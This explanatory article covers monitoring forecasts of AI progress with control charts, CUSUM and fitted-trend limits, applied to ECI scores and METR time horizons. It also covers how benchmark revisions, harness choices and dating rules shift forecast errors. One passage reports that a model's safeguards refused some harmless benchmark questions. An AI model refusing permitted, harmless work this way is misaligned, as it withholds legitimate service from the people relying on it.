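# Monitoring AI capability forecasts against benchmark results with control limits

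## What it means to monitor a forecast with a control chart

A capability forecast predicts how fast the scores of artificial intelligence (AI) models will rise on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers test them. Many such forecasts extend a line fitted to past scores plotted against the models' release dates. Each new model's score can then be checked against the line. A control chart plots the difference between each result and its forecast, in order, with an upper and a lower limit that chance alone would rarely cross. Engineers devised the chart to monitor factory production, and in the 1960s statisticians adapted the same methods to sales forecasts.

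When a new model scores above the forecast line, progress may have sped up, making the forecast wrong. The forecast may also be as good as it ever was, since a line through the middle of scattered points leaves about half of them above it. To judge which explanation is more likely, the forecaster has to compare the gap between the score and the line with the gaps that were normal while the forecast was working, and has to decide before the model is released how large a gap would be too large.

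### An invented series

Suppose a forecaster has the scores of twelve past models on some index. A line that rises two points a month fits them well, and the scores scatter around it with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 points. When scatter follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of the points lie within one standard deviation of the line. These twelve scores are the baseline, which the forecaster uses to fit the line and estimate the usual scatter around it. The forecaster extends the line, and six more models come out over the next eleven months.

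| Model | Month | Forecast | Published result | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 102 | 103 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 106 | 104 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 110 | 109 | −1 |
| D | 6 | 112 | 114 | +2 |
| E | 9 | 118 | 123 | +5 |
| F | 11 | 122 | 125 | +3 |

A forecast error is the published result minus the forecast for that date, so it is positive when AI did better than forecast. A control chart plots the six errors in order around a horizontal line at zero, with upper and lower control limits. An error outside the limits is a signal. All six errors lie inside limits set three standard deviations from zero, at +6 and −6, but model E's error is a signal if the limits are set at two standard deviations, +4 and −4.

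The six errors don't show whether that signal is correct. If the index's underlying trend is still two points a month, the narrow limits have produced a false alarm, a signal when the forecast is still sound. If progress did quicken around month 6, the signal is correct and the wide limits have not yet signalled a real change. When a forecast is sound, an error of five points or more in either direction occurs about once in 80 results. Across six models, though, a sound forecast has a 24% chance of at least one error outside the narrow limits.

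### False alarms, missed changes and run length

Statisticians compare sets of control limits by their average run length, which is the average number of results charted up to and including the one that triggers a signal. A good chart has a long average run length while the forecast is sound and a short one after the forecast has failed.

In the simplest case, errors are independent and normally distributed, and 99.73% of them fall within three standard deviations of zero. Each result on a sound forecast then has a 0.27% chance of causing a false alarm. When the chance of a signal is the same number *p* at every result, the average wait for one is 1/*p* results, so limits at three standard deviations give the standard figure of one false alarm in about 370 results. The same formula gives the average wait after a forecast has failed. If results now come in one standard deviation higher than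 forecast on average, an error crosses the upper limit when it lands more than two standard deviations above its new average. The chance of that is about 2.3%, so the average wait for a signal is about 44 results.

| Control limits | Forecast sound | Results one standard deviation too high | Results two standard deviations too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 standard deviations | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| ±2.5 standard deviations | 81 | 15 | 3 |
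| ±3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 6 |

Widening the limits from two standard deviations to three makes false alarms about 17 times rarer, but a shift of one standard deviation then takes about seven times as long to detect. If the chart judges each error by itself, changing the width always improves one at the expense of the other, so the forecaster has to decide whether false alarms or slow detection is worse. Narrow limits are fine for someone who would respond to an alarm by spending an afternoon rereading the data, while an organization that would change a policy needs wide ones. Improving both requires less scatter in the errors or a rule that uses several errors together, such as one that reacts to a long run of errors on one side of zero.

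The figure of 370 is an average, and the waits vary widely. Half of all sound forecasts would have their first false alarm by about the 257th result, and one in twenty would have it within the first twenty. The figure also depends on the errors being independent and normal, with a known amount of scatter, but a forecaster of AI progress has to estimate the scatter from a short baseline and has little reason to expect the errors to be independent.

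The table also models a failed forecast as off by a constant amount. If a forecast gets the pace wrong, its errors grow over time. If the invented index had risen by three points a month from the start, instead of two, the average error would have been 1 point in month 1, 6 in month 6 and 11 in month 11, almost double the wide limit. So for a trend forecast, the time since the baseline matters as well as the number of results.

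### From factory charts to sales forecasts

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Labs in 1924. Kernel Crush (2026), a personal write-up on monitoring language models, illustrates the idea with steel rods that should be 10 mm thick, where the factory accepts anything between 9.95 and 10.05 mm. A rod of 10.8 mm stops the line, but a slow drift in the average, from 10.01 mm on the first day to 10.03 mm on the third, does not, because the rods still pass inspection. The acceptance bounds come from what the customer needs, whereas control limits come from the scatter of the process, so they can expose a drift while the rods are still usable. Similarly, a forecast error can lie outside the control limits and be too small to matter to anyone's plans, or lie inside them and matter a good deal.

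In a factory, the engineer ordinarily measures a small sample of items at a time and plots the sample means on one chart and the spread within each sample on another. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) explains that the process counts as in control only if all the points fall within the limits and form no obvious pattern. If a point falls outside the limits, or the points form an obvious pattern inside them, there may be an assignable cause, meaning a specific fault that can be found.

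CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of standardised errors, less an allowance, and signals when the total passes a set height. Small errors in the same direction add up, even when a chart of individual errors would flag none of them. Harrison and Davies brought the technique from process control to sales forecasting in 1964. *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques* distinguishes two uses, detecting a change in the pattern of customer demand and detecting that a forecasting system is no longer adequate. It also discusses how to tell a change in trend from a change in the average level of demand. Forecasters of AI progress have the same problem, since a new training method might raise scores once or make them climb faster from then on, and the two look alike at first.

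A tracking signal is the sum of forecast errors divided by their mean absolute size. Trigg replaced both quantities with smoothed averages that give recent errors more weight. *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts*, a set of textbook notes from Baylor University, lists both his signal and a plain plot of forecast errors with upper and lower limits, and cautions that there is no single best way to track a forecast. It also says that sectors with rapid technological change should expect larger errors, and that one source of error is a change in the definition of what the data measure. Both points are relevant to AI.

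### The two measures: ECI and the time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, computes it from results on many benchmarks, so that models stay comparable after any one benchmark has become too easy. The calculation uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model of capability *C* has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D* and slope α, which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130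 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A value of 155 therefore has no meaning on its own, but in theory a ten-point difference represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it from a suite of software and research tasks. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. On this suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually work with their logarithms, which turn steady exponential growth into a straight line, and state the pace as a doubling time. Time horizons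 and ECI scores tend to move together. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

### How AI results differ from factory data

Unlike measurements of a rod's diameter, results on both measures are few and arrive on irregular dates, and the publishers revise the measures themselves.

In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, 13 models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every 53 days on average. A factory can produce that many measurements in minutes. Limits at three standard deviations need 44 results on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation, which would take more than six years at this pace. When nothing has shifted, they give a false alarm once every 370 results on average, or once in more than fifty years. The usual factory limits would therefore make false alarms very rare, but the chart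 would be nearly useless for catching modest shifts. This is a strong argument for narrower limits, or for methods that pool several errors, when monitoring AI forecasts.

The intervals between results are also uneven. The records of OpenAI's o1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 104 days apart, but only 16 days separated those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. Companies choose when to release, and evaluators choose what to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay a measurement or cause METR to skip a release. A run length counted in results therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, which is why Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its analysis on scores interpolated day by day.

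Revision is the most awkward of these differences, because it can move points that are already on the chart. Epoch AI fits all its models and benchmarks jointly, so new data can shift the score of an old model. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model from November 2025, scores 153.99 in one of its tables and 153.06 in another. METR's change to Time Horizon 1.1 had larger effects. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. Even so, a forecaster who fitted a line to the old estimates and then charted the new ones would have seen errors even without any new models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about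 a particular version of a measurement system as much as about a curve.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a control chart of AI capability forecasts. Two related works use cumulative-sum (CUSUM) tests, but neither compares a published result with an earlier forecast. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a test on the daily median scores of models already in use, to detect models that get worse after release. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies CUSUM to the correlations among AI benchmarks and finds a break in early 2024.

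The nearest practice is testing for breaks in a trend, in which an analyst looks for a date at which the slope of an existing series of scores changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, built a detector of this kind, described it as "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggested that methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that deals with data checked as they arrive, might work better. Control charts belong to that branch. A break test fits its lines to the same results that it judges, so an unusually strong new model shifts the fitted trend towards its own score. The new model does not affect the line on a control chart with a frozen forecast, one whose formula and data the forecaster fixed before the results appeared.

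## Fixing the forecast and the list of results before monitoring starts

Freezing a forecast includes deciding in advance which published score will count for each model. A new model often has several, and the choice among them can decide whether its error falls inside the control limits. With limits at two standard deviations, a sound forecast gives a false alarm on about 4.6% of results. If a forecaster looks at three defensible versions of each result and keeps the one furthest from the forecast, that rate would rise to about 13% if the versions were fully independent. Published versions of one score share much of their error, so the real rate would be lower. Someone who dislikes an alarm can also pick a version of the score that doesn't trigger it.

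A dated note, written before the first result to be checked comes out, protects the forecast and the list of results from later changes. Costa kept the evidence for his 2026 audit this way. He closed the record on 12 August 2026, made separate dated entries for releases, results, revisions and corrections, and listed four systems he knew he had left out.

### The formula and the baseline

The formula has to be explicit enough for anyone to compute the same forecast for any date. Ho and colleagues published a forecast that almost meets this standard. They estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on their own capability scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Their text gives the gain over the three years to October 2028 as about 1.65 units, but a figure caption gives it as 1.8. The two models that anchor ECI at 130 and 150 are 0.84 units apart on that scale, so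 a unit is worth about 24 ECI points. The forecast gain is therefore roughly 13 points a year, and the text and caption differ by more than 3 points, which is large compared with the errors that a control chart is used to assess.

A straight line is one of many curves a forecaster could choose. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to ECI and other measures, from a constant pace to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well. A forecaster who hasn't committed to one curve can react to a high score by switching to a curve that passes through it, which removes the signal. Epoch AI's method of comparing curves can also be used to choose one in advance. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted later results, then added one observation and repeated the process, judging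 the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. A forecaster can do all of this within the baseline and stop before monitoring starts.

The first entry in the baseline also affects the forecast. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year among other models, so a single line fitted to both groups would not describe either well. For the reasoning models, Epoch AI starts the series in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.6, while the worked example below starts with o1 in December. Adding o1-mini would make the fitted line about 1.4 points a year steeper, so a high score in 2026 would look less surprising. Either start is defensible, but only if it is chosen before the 2026 results are in.

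### The scale

Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months, and a forecaster draws a straight line through 120 minutes in month 8 and 240 minutes in month 12. The line predicts 360 minutes for month 16 and 480 for month 20. If the doubling continues, the results are 480 and 960, so the error grows from 120 to 480 minutes although the pace never changed. A straight line through the same two points on a logarithmic scale predicts both results exactly. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is also much closer to symmetrical in doublings than in minutes, since it runs from about half the estimated horizon to a little over twice.

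The logarithm has a weakness in the range of short tasks. In METR's standard method, the chance *p* that an AI completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes follows

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*,

with *a* and *b* estimated for each AI. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). The formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI at an even rate as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's results for 26 AIs by putting a flexible curve, the same for every AI, in place of log₂ *t*. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, and their refitted estimates predicted held-out results better.

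An AI therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although a log scale shows both as the same tenfold step. If a baseline includes models with horizons below 30 minutes, its slope may be too steep for later models, and steady progress would then look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially. Their result is a reason to start a time-horizon baseline after the best models had passed 30 minutes, and to keep the log scale after that.

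A score between 0% and 100% needs a different transformation, the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the left side of METR's formula. In ECI's formula, steady gains in capability produce steady gains in logits. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, close to that of ARC-AGI, the scores are as follows.

| Model's ECI above the benchmark's difficulty | Expected score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
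| 10 | 88.1% | 2 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 4 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 6 |

A straight line through the raw percentages in the first two rows forecasts 126% for the third. The actual score of 98% then looks like a large shortfall, even though the models improved by ten points each time. The logit also needs care at low scores, because guessing alone earns about 25% on four-option questions. In one of its indices, Epoch AI first rescales each score between the guessing rate and the best attainable score. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

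The choice of scale changed the result when Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. He regressed the new scores on the old ones, where a slope of 1 means that the new test shifts every model by the same amount. The same twelve scores gave a slope of 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 on the raw scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Costa notes that six models are too few to prove that the logit scale is right, but a forecaster who could choose the scale after seeing the results could report either a uniform shift or a near doubling of the pace. An index such as ECI needs no transformation because its logistic formula already applies one.

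### Why a benchmark near its ceiling cannot be charted

Changing the scale does not fix a benchmark that models have nearly solved. In the logistic formula, the gain in score per point of capability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). At a score of 98%, this gain is about a thirteenth of its value at 50%, so two models of very different ability get almost the same score. If the forecast is 97%, a result can exceed it by at most 3 percentage points, and no result can signal that progress has sped up.

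The logit scale has the opposite problem, because it makes tiny differences large. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has 43 problems in its corrected version. One more solved problem moves the logit by 0.09 in the middle of the range, from 21 to 22, but by 0.72 near the top, from 41 to 42. A perfect score has no finite logit. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model solved 98% of the tier. *Claude Opus 4.5*, the page for that model in Epoch AI's index, now lists 100% as the best score and 20% for GPT-5 Pro, which was released in October 2025. The tier thus went from hard to unusable for charting in about a year.

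Time horizons have no upper bound in principle, but any set of tasks can only measure them up to a point. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a set of charts on AI progress, puts the frontier at roughly 17 hours and notes that METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's plot as ending with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. The note should therefore name a range outside which the forecaster will stop charting, for instance below 10% or above 90% on a benchmark. Otherwise the forecaster will have to decide whether to retire a measure just when its latest result is awkward.

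### Revisions of the measure

Forecasters usually know that scores get revised but underestimate by how much. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. *Four Models, Three Points Apart*, a trade article from Tech Jacks Solutions, gives the model's first ECI score, dated 29 April, as 159, with a 90% interval from 155 to 161. ProPakistani reported a score of 160 in June, and Epoch AI's tables listed 161.3 in mid-2026 and 161.7 in early September. Some of this increase may come from new benchmark results for the model, and some from Epoch AI's joint refits.

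The drift can change which models count as records. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro 161 to 160. In the mid-2026 table it trailed 161.0 to 161.3, and in September it led again, 162.5 to 161.7. Whether June 2026 has a record to chart therefore depends on when the forecaster downloads the file.

Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 159 in July according to Smol AI, a news digest, and 161.6 in September. Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 each gained between 1.5 and 2.7 points after their first scores. Three cases, partly from secondary reports, don't establish a pattern. But if first scores do tend to rise, fitting a line to settled scores and then charting each new model's first score will make the errors about two points too low, enough to hide a moderate speed-up. Taking every score at the same delay after release, say two months, avoids the problem but makes the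 chart slower.

The scores of old models also change. Between the September table and the copies of November 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 150.0 to 152, and GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 126.2 to the 122 that Globaia gives. The gap grew from about 24 points to 30, so the measured pace of progress between the two models rose by a quarter with no new model involved.

METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 also stretched the scale. Costa regressed the new horizons on the old, both in base-2 logarithms, for the seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would have meant that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, so a frozen line would only need shifting up or down. Instead, one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new. This turns the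 old pace of one doubling every 165 days into one every 137, close to METR's revised figure of 131. If the forecast line were frozen on version 1.0, the stretch alone would add almost half a doubling a year to the errors.

This is a single-author preprint with seven data points, and the slope's interval barely excludes 1. Dropping one system at a time gives slopes from 1.13 to 1.28. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 common systems, more than METR's two versions share. The direction is credible because METR's doubling times moved the same way, but 1.206 is too uncertain to use as a conversion factor.

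METR revised its estimates again in March 2026, when a correction to its modelling cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day pace. In June it published three time horizons for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said the figures were not robust. A rule such as "use METR's estimate" doesn't determine which of the three to plot. The note should cover such cases, and the safest rule is to leave the result off the chart and record why. Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests that more revisions may come, because a variant of METR's method in which all AIs share one value of *b* beat the standard version on all but one of twelve measures of predictive accuracy.

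Corrections to a benchmark's questions can produce the largest jumps. Epoch AI reissued FrontierMath in June 2026 after it found errors in 42% of the problems. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 40% on Tier 4 of the old set in April, but marked the evaluation method as unconfirmed. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the corrected set GPT-5.5, which is weaker than GPT-5.5 Pro by ECI, scored about 75% and Fable 5 scored 88%. A chart that combined the two sets would show a jump of 35 points or more within two months, probably mostly because of the corrections.

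Epoch AI lists scores on the corrected set for older models, so a forecaster can rebuild the baseline. Not every publisher makes that possible. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes a composite called the Intelligence Index. On 3 September, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted its finding that GPT-6 Astra scored 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, after revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two models equally. The next version of the index re-scored only the newest models, so Globaia dropped it from its charts.

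Before building a forecast on a measure, it is useful to check whether its publisher re-scores old models. If it does, the forecaster can save a copy of the score table on the day the forecast is frozen and compute every error twice after each new edition, once against the frozen line and once against a line fitted by the same rule to the revised scores of the same baseline models. An error that crosses the control limits only against the frozen line probably comes from the revision.

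### Which models count

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. The first charts only the record series, the models that beat every earlier one. This matches what most people mean by the frontier, but it selects for high scores, which affects the errors. The second charts only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which removes that selection but misses surprises from other companies. The third carries the current record forward day by day. With a new record every 53 days on average, the chart would show each result about 53 times, and one high score would look like a long run of them. The fourth interpolates day by day between records. This corrects for frequent releases but can't be used for live monitoring, because today's value depends on a record that nobody has set yet.

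Epoch AI's conclusion that progress had accelerated held under all four. A single error on a chart is more sensitive to such choices. OpenAI sells some models in both an ordinary version and a more expensive "Pro" version, and in the mid-2026 table the Pro version scored higher by 1.0 points for GPT-5.2, 1.7 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.5. If a rule covers "main releases" without mentioning Pro versions, someone has to choose after the fact which version to use for April 2026, and that choice changes the result by 2.7 points.

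Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only after it has results on at least four benchmarks, so a model can join the record series weeks after its release, perhaps after a weaker model has taken its place. Forecasters should state in the note whether they will add such late models to the list.

### Whose score, and with what settings

Developers can publish their own scores on the day of release, but they choose which results to include. Independent scores take longer but are published whether or not they are favorable. ECI uses both. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, and says it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect. Anthropic also keeps an internal version of ECI with many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A forecaster should use the same source from the baseline onwards,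 because switching partway through can look like a change in AI capabilities.

One evaluator can publish two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, with two harnesses (the software that presents tasks to a model and manages its memory and tools). Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI lists the 99.9% score. That score may better indicate what customers can get from the model, so a forecast of attainable performance could reasonably use it. But if the forecast's baseline comes from the standard harness, comparing the forecast with the 99.9% score would add 37 points to the error because of the change in software.

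Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works before answering, raises a similar problem. Many evaluators run each model at its highest effort, but developers keep adding higher settings. In the mid-2026 table, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at "high", GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" and Fable 5 at "max". A forecast of the best obtainable score should include gains from higher settings, but a forecast of performance at a fixed cost should not. ECI doesn't separate out these gains because it gives each model one score. For example, GPT-5.5 has 158.6 in both the low-effort and highest-effort rows.

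Anthropic's safeguards also complicated Fable 5's results by refusing some harmless test questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis allowed this fallback, which happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index and 9% of the questions in its separate test of knowledge and hallucination. The resulting scores measure the two models together. They are suitable for a chart of what customers receive, provided the forecaster decided to use them before seeing which treatment of refusals gives the larger error.

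### Which date

The forecast for a result depends on the result's date, so the same score looks better with an earlier date. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI records a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and a release date of 16 April 2025. At 14 points a year, the forecast rises about 4.5 points over those 117 days. As a result, o3 would be far above the trend if dated by its announcement, but not unusual if dated by its release.

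Announcement dates come closest to when the capability existed, but companies decide when to announce and sometimes test a preliminary version. Release dates are easier to verify, although staged releases have made them less clear. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a launch on 3 September limited at first to businesses, and Willison, writing that day, was still waiting for access. Each week of ambiguity in the date changes the comparison with the forecast by roughly a quarter of a point. That is tolerable if the dating rule is consistent, such as always using the first day any outside customer can use the model.

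### The data for the worked example

The worked example charts ECI on its raw scale. It uses Epoch AI's scores regardless of the settings used to produce them, and dates each model by its release. When more than one model sets a record in a calendar month, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro did in March 2026, it counts only the highest.

| Release date | Model | ECI | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | Baseline |
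| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | Baseline |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | Baseline |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | Baseline |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Baseline |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | Baseline |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | Baseline |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | Baseline |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | To check |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | To check |
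| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | To check |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | To check |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | To check |

The first eleven values come from the mid-2026 table that Epoch AI published with a note on how long GPT-4 had led the index. The note appeared in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 8 July. The last two values are from September. The value for Claude Fable 5 comes from the table published early that month, and the value for GPT-6 Astra, which has no decimal place, comes from Epoch AI's page on that model.

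About half a point of the error for June probably comes from mixing editions of the table, because the records of February, March and April 2026 are 0.4 to 0.6 points higher in the early-September table than in the example. A difference of this size matters because all eight baseline results lie within about a point and a half of a straight line. If the example had used only the mid-2026 table, it would have had no record for June.

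The example is also a reconstruction. A forecaster who froze the line at the end of 2025 would have used the edition of that time, which had Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 instead of 153.4. The mid-2026 values come from a joint fit that included models released after the baseline closed, so the later results slightly influenced the numbers used to judge them. The example therefore shows how the method works on real scores, but it is weaker evidence about any particular forecast than a chart kept from December 2025 would have been. It leaves out a later record listed by Globaia, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, because that score comes from the edition that had moved GPT-4's score by four points.

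## Setting control limits around a fitted trend line

Businesses often check a forecast by seeing whether new figures fall inside its confidence limits. *Performance Step*, a page in the manual of the statistical software company SAS, describes this check and warns that a figure outside the limits can come from a data error or a changed definition as well as from a real change in the process. The limits around a trend line have to allow for uncertainty in the line itself. A baseline of eight AI models leaves the line quite uncertain, and the uncertainty grows as the forecast gets older.

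### Fitting the line

The baseline of the worked example consists of the eight record scores from December 2024 to December 2025 in the previous section's table. The method of least squares picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the scores and the line as small as possible. With *t* for a model's release date, *y* for its score, and *t̄* and *ȳ* for the averages of the dates and scores, the slope is

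*b* = Sxy / Sxx, where Sxy = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) and Sxx = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)².

Sxx measures the spread of the release dates, and Sxy is large when later models have higher scores. The line passes through the point (*t̄*, *ȳ*), so the slope and the two averages are enough to draw it.

In the example, the average date is 7 July 2025 and the average score is 148.9. With time in years, Sxy is 9.68 and Sxx is 0.833, so the slope is 11.6 points a year. The forecast for any date is 148.9 plus 11.6 times the number of years since 7 July 2025. The forecast for 3 September 2026, 1.16 years later, is 162.4.

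The vertical distances between the baseline scores and the line are called residuals. They range from −1.3 for GPT-5 Pro to +0.8 for o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and their squares add up to 3.66. The residual standard deviation *s* estimates the normal scatter around the line:

*s* = √(sum of squared residuals / (*n* − 2)) = √(3.66 / 6) = 0.78.

The divisor is *n* − 2 instead of *n* because fitting pulls the line towards the data. A line fits any two points perfectly, however scattered the underlying process is, so two results give no information about scatter. Each further result adds one independent piece of information, called a degree of freedom, and this baseline has six.

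### The standard error of a new result

If the forecast is sound, a new model's score can still differ from it for three reasons. The score has scatter of its own, with variance (the square of the standard deviation) *s*². The height of the line is uncertain because it depends on the average of only *n* scattered scores, which adds *s*²/*n*. The slope is uncertain too, with variance *s*²/Sxx. An error in the slope has no effect at the average date and grows in proportion to the distance from it, so its contribution to the variance is *s*²(*t* − *t̄*)²/Sxx. When the scatter of each score is independent of the others, the three variances add, and the standard error of a new result at date *t* is

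*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)²/Sxx).

For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the three variances are 0.61 for the model's own scatter, 0.08 for the height of the line and 0.98 for the slope. They sum to 1.67, and the square root of that, 1.29, is the standard error. The slope accounts for 59% of the variance in September, compared with 27% in February, which is why the limits widen with time. By late January 2027 the standard error would be twice *s*. A longer baseline would slow the widening, because Sxx rises with the spread of dates. Adding more models in the same twelve months would help less.

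The formula accounts for error in estimating a constant slope but not for changes in the slope itself, because the chart is meant to detect those changes.

Dividing each forecast error by its standard error gives a standardised error, so that results from different dates can be compared.

| Release date | Model | Forecast | Result | Forecast error | Standard error | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
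| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.7 | 155.9 | +0.2 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.6 | 157.9 | +1.3 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.1 | 161.3 | +3.2 | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 159.6 | 162.5 | +2.9 | 1.14 | 2.5 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 162.4 | 167 | +4.6 | 1.29 | 3.6 |

All five errors are positive, a pattern that the tests in the next section use. The control limits in this section test whether any one error is too large to attribute to chance.

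### Three limits on the same errors

The simplest limits follow the factory rule and sit three times *s*, or 2.3 points, on either side of zero. More careful limits are the standard error multiplied by a number from Student's *t* distribution, which describes standardised errors when the forecaster estimates the scatter from a small sample. With six degrees of freedom, 95% of standardised errors from a sound forecast lie within 2.45 of zero, and 99.73% lie within 4.90. A multiplier of 4.90 therefore gives the 0.27% false-alarm rate that engineers expect of three-standard-deviation limits.

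| Result | Forecast error | 3*s* limit | 95% limit | 99.73% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | +0.2 | ±2.3 | ±2.4 | ±4.7 |
| March | +1.3 | ±2.3 | ±2.5 | ±4.9 |
| April | +3.2 | ±2.3 | ±2.6 | ±5.3 |
| June | +2.9 | ±2.3 | ±2.8 | ±5.6 |
| September | +4.6 | ±2.3 | ±3.2 | ±6.3 |

The 3*s* limit and the 95% limit both make April, June and September signals. The 99.73% limit gives no signal at all.

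The agreement between the first two is partly a coincidence. A factory engineer can usually treat the scatter and the centre line as known, because the baseline contains many measurements. Here both are uncertain, and the 3*s* limit ignores that. With six degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval for the true scatter runs from 0.5 to 1.7 points. If the true figure were 1.7, September's standardised error would be 1.6 instead of 3.6, which would be unremarkable. Once both uncertainties are included, the 3*s* limit gives a false alarm on about 5% of results in February, which makes it close to a 95% limit, and on 12% in September. Its users would expect 0.27%.

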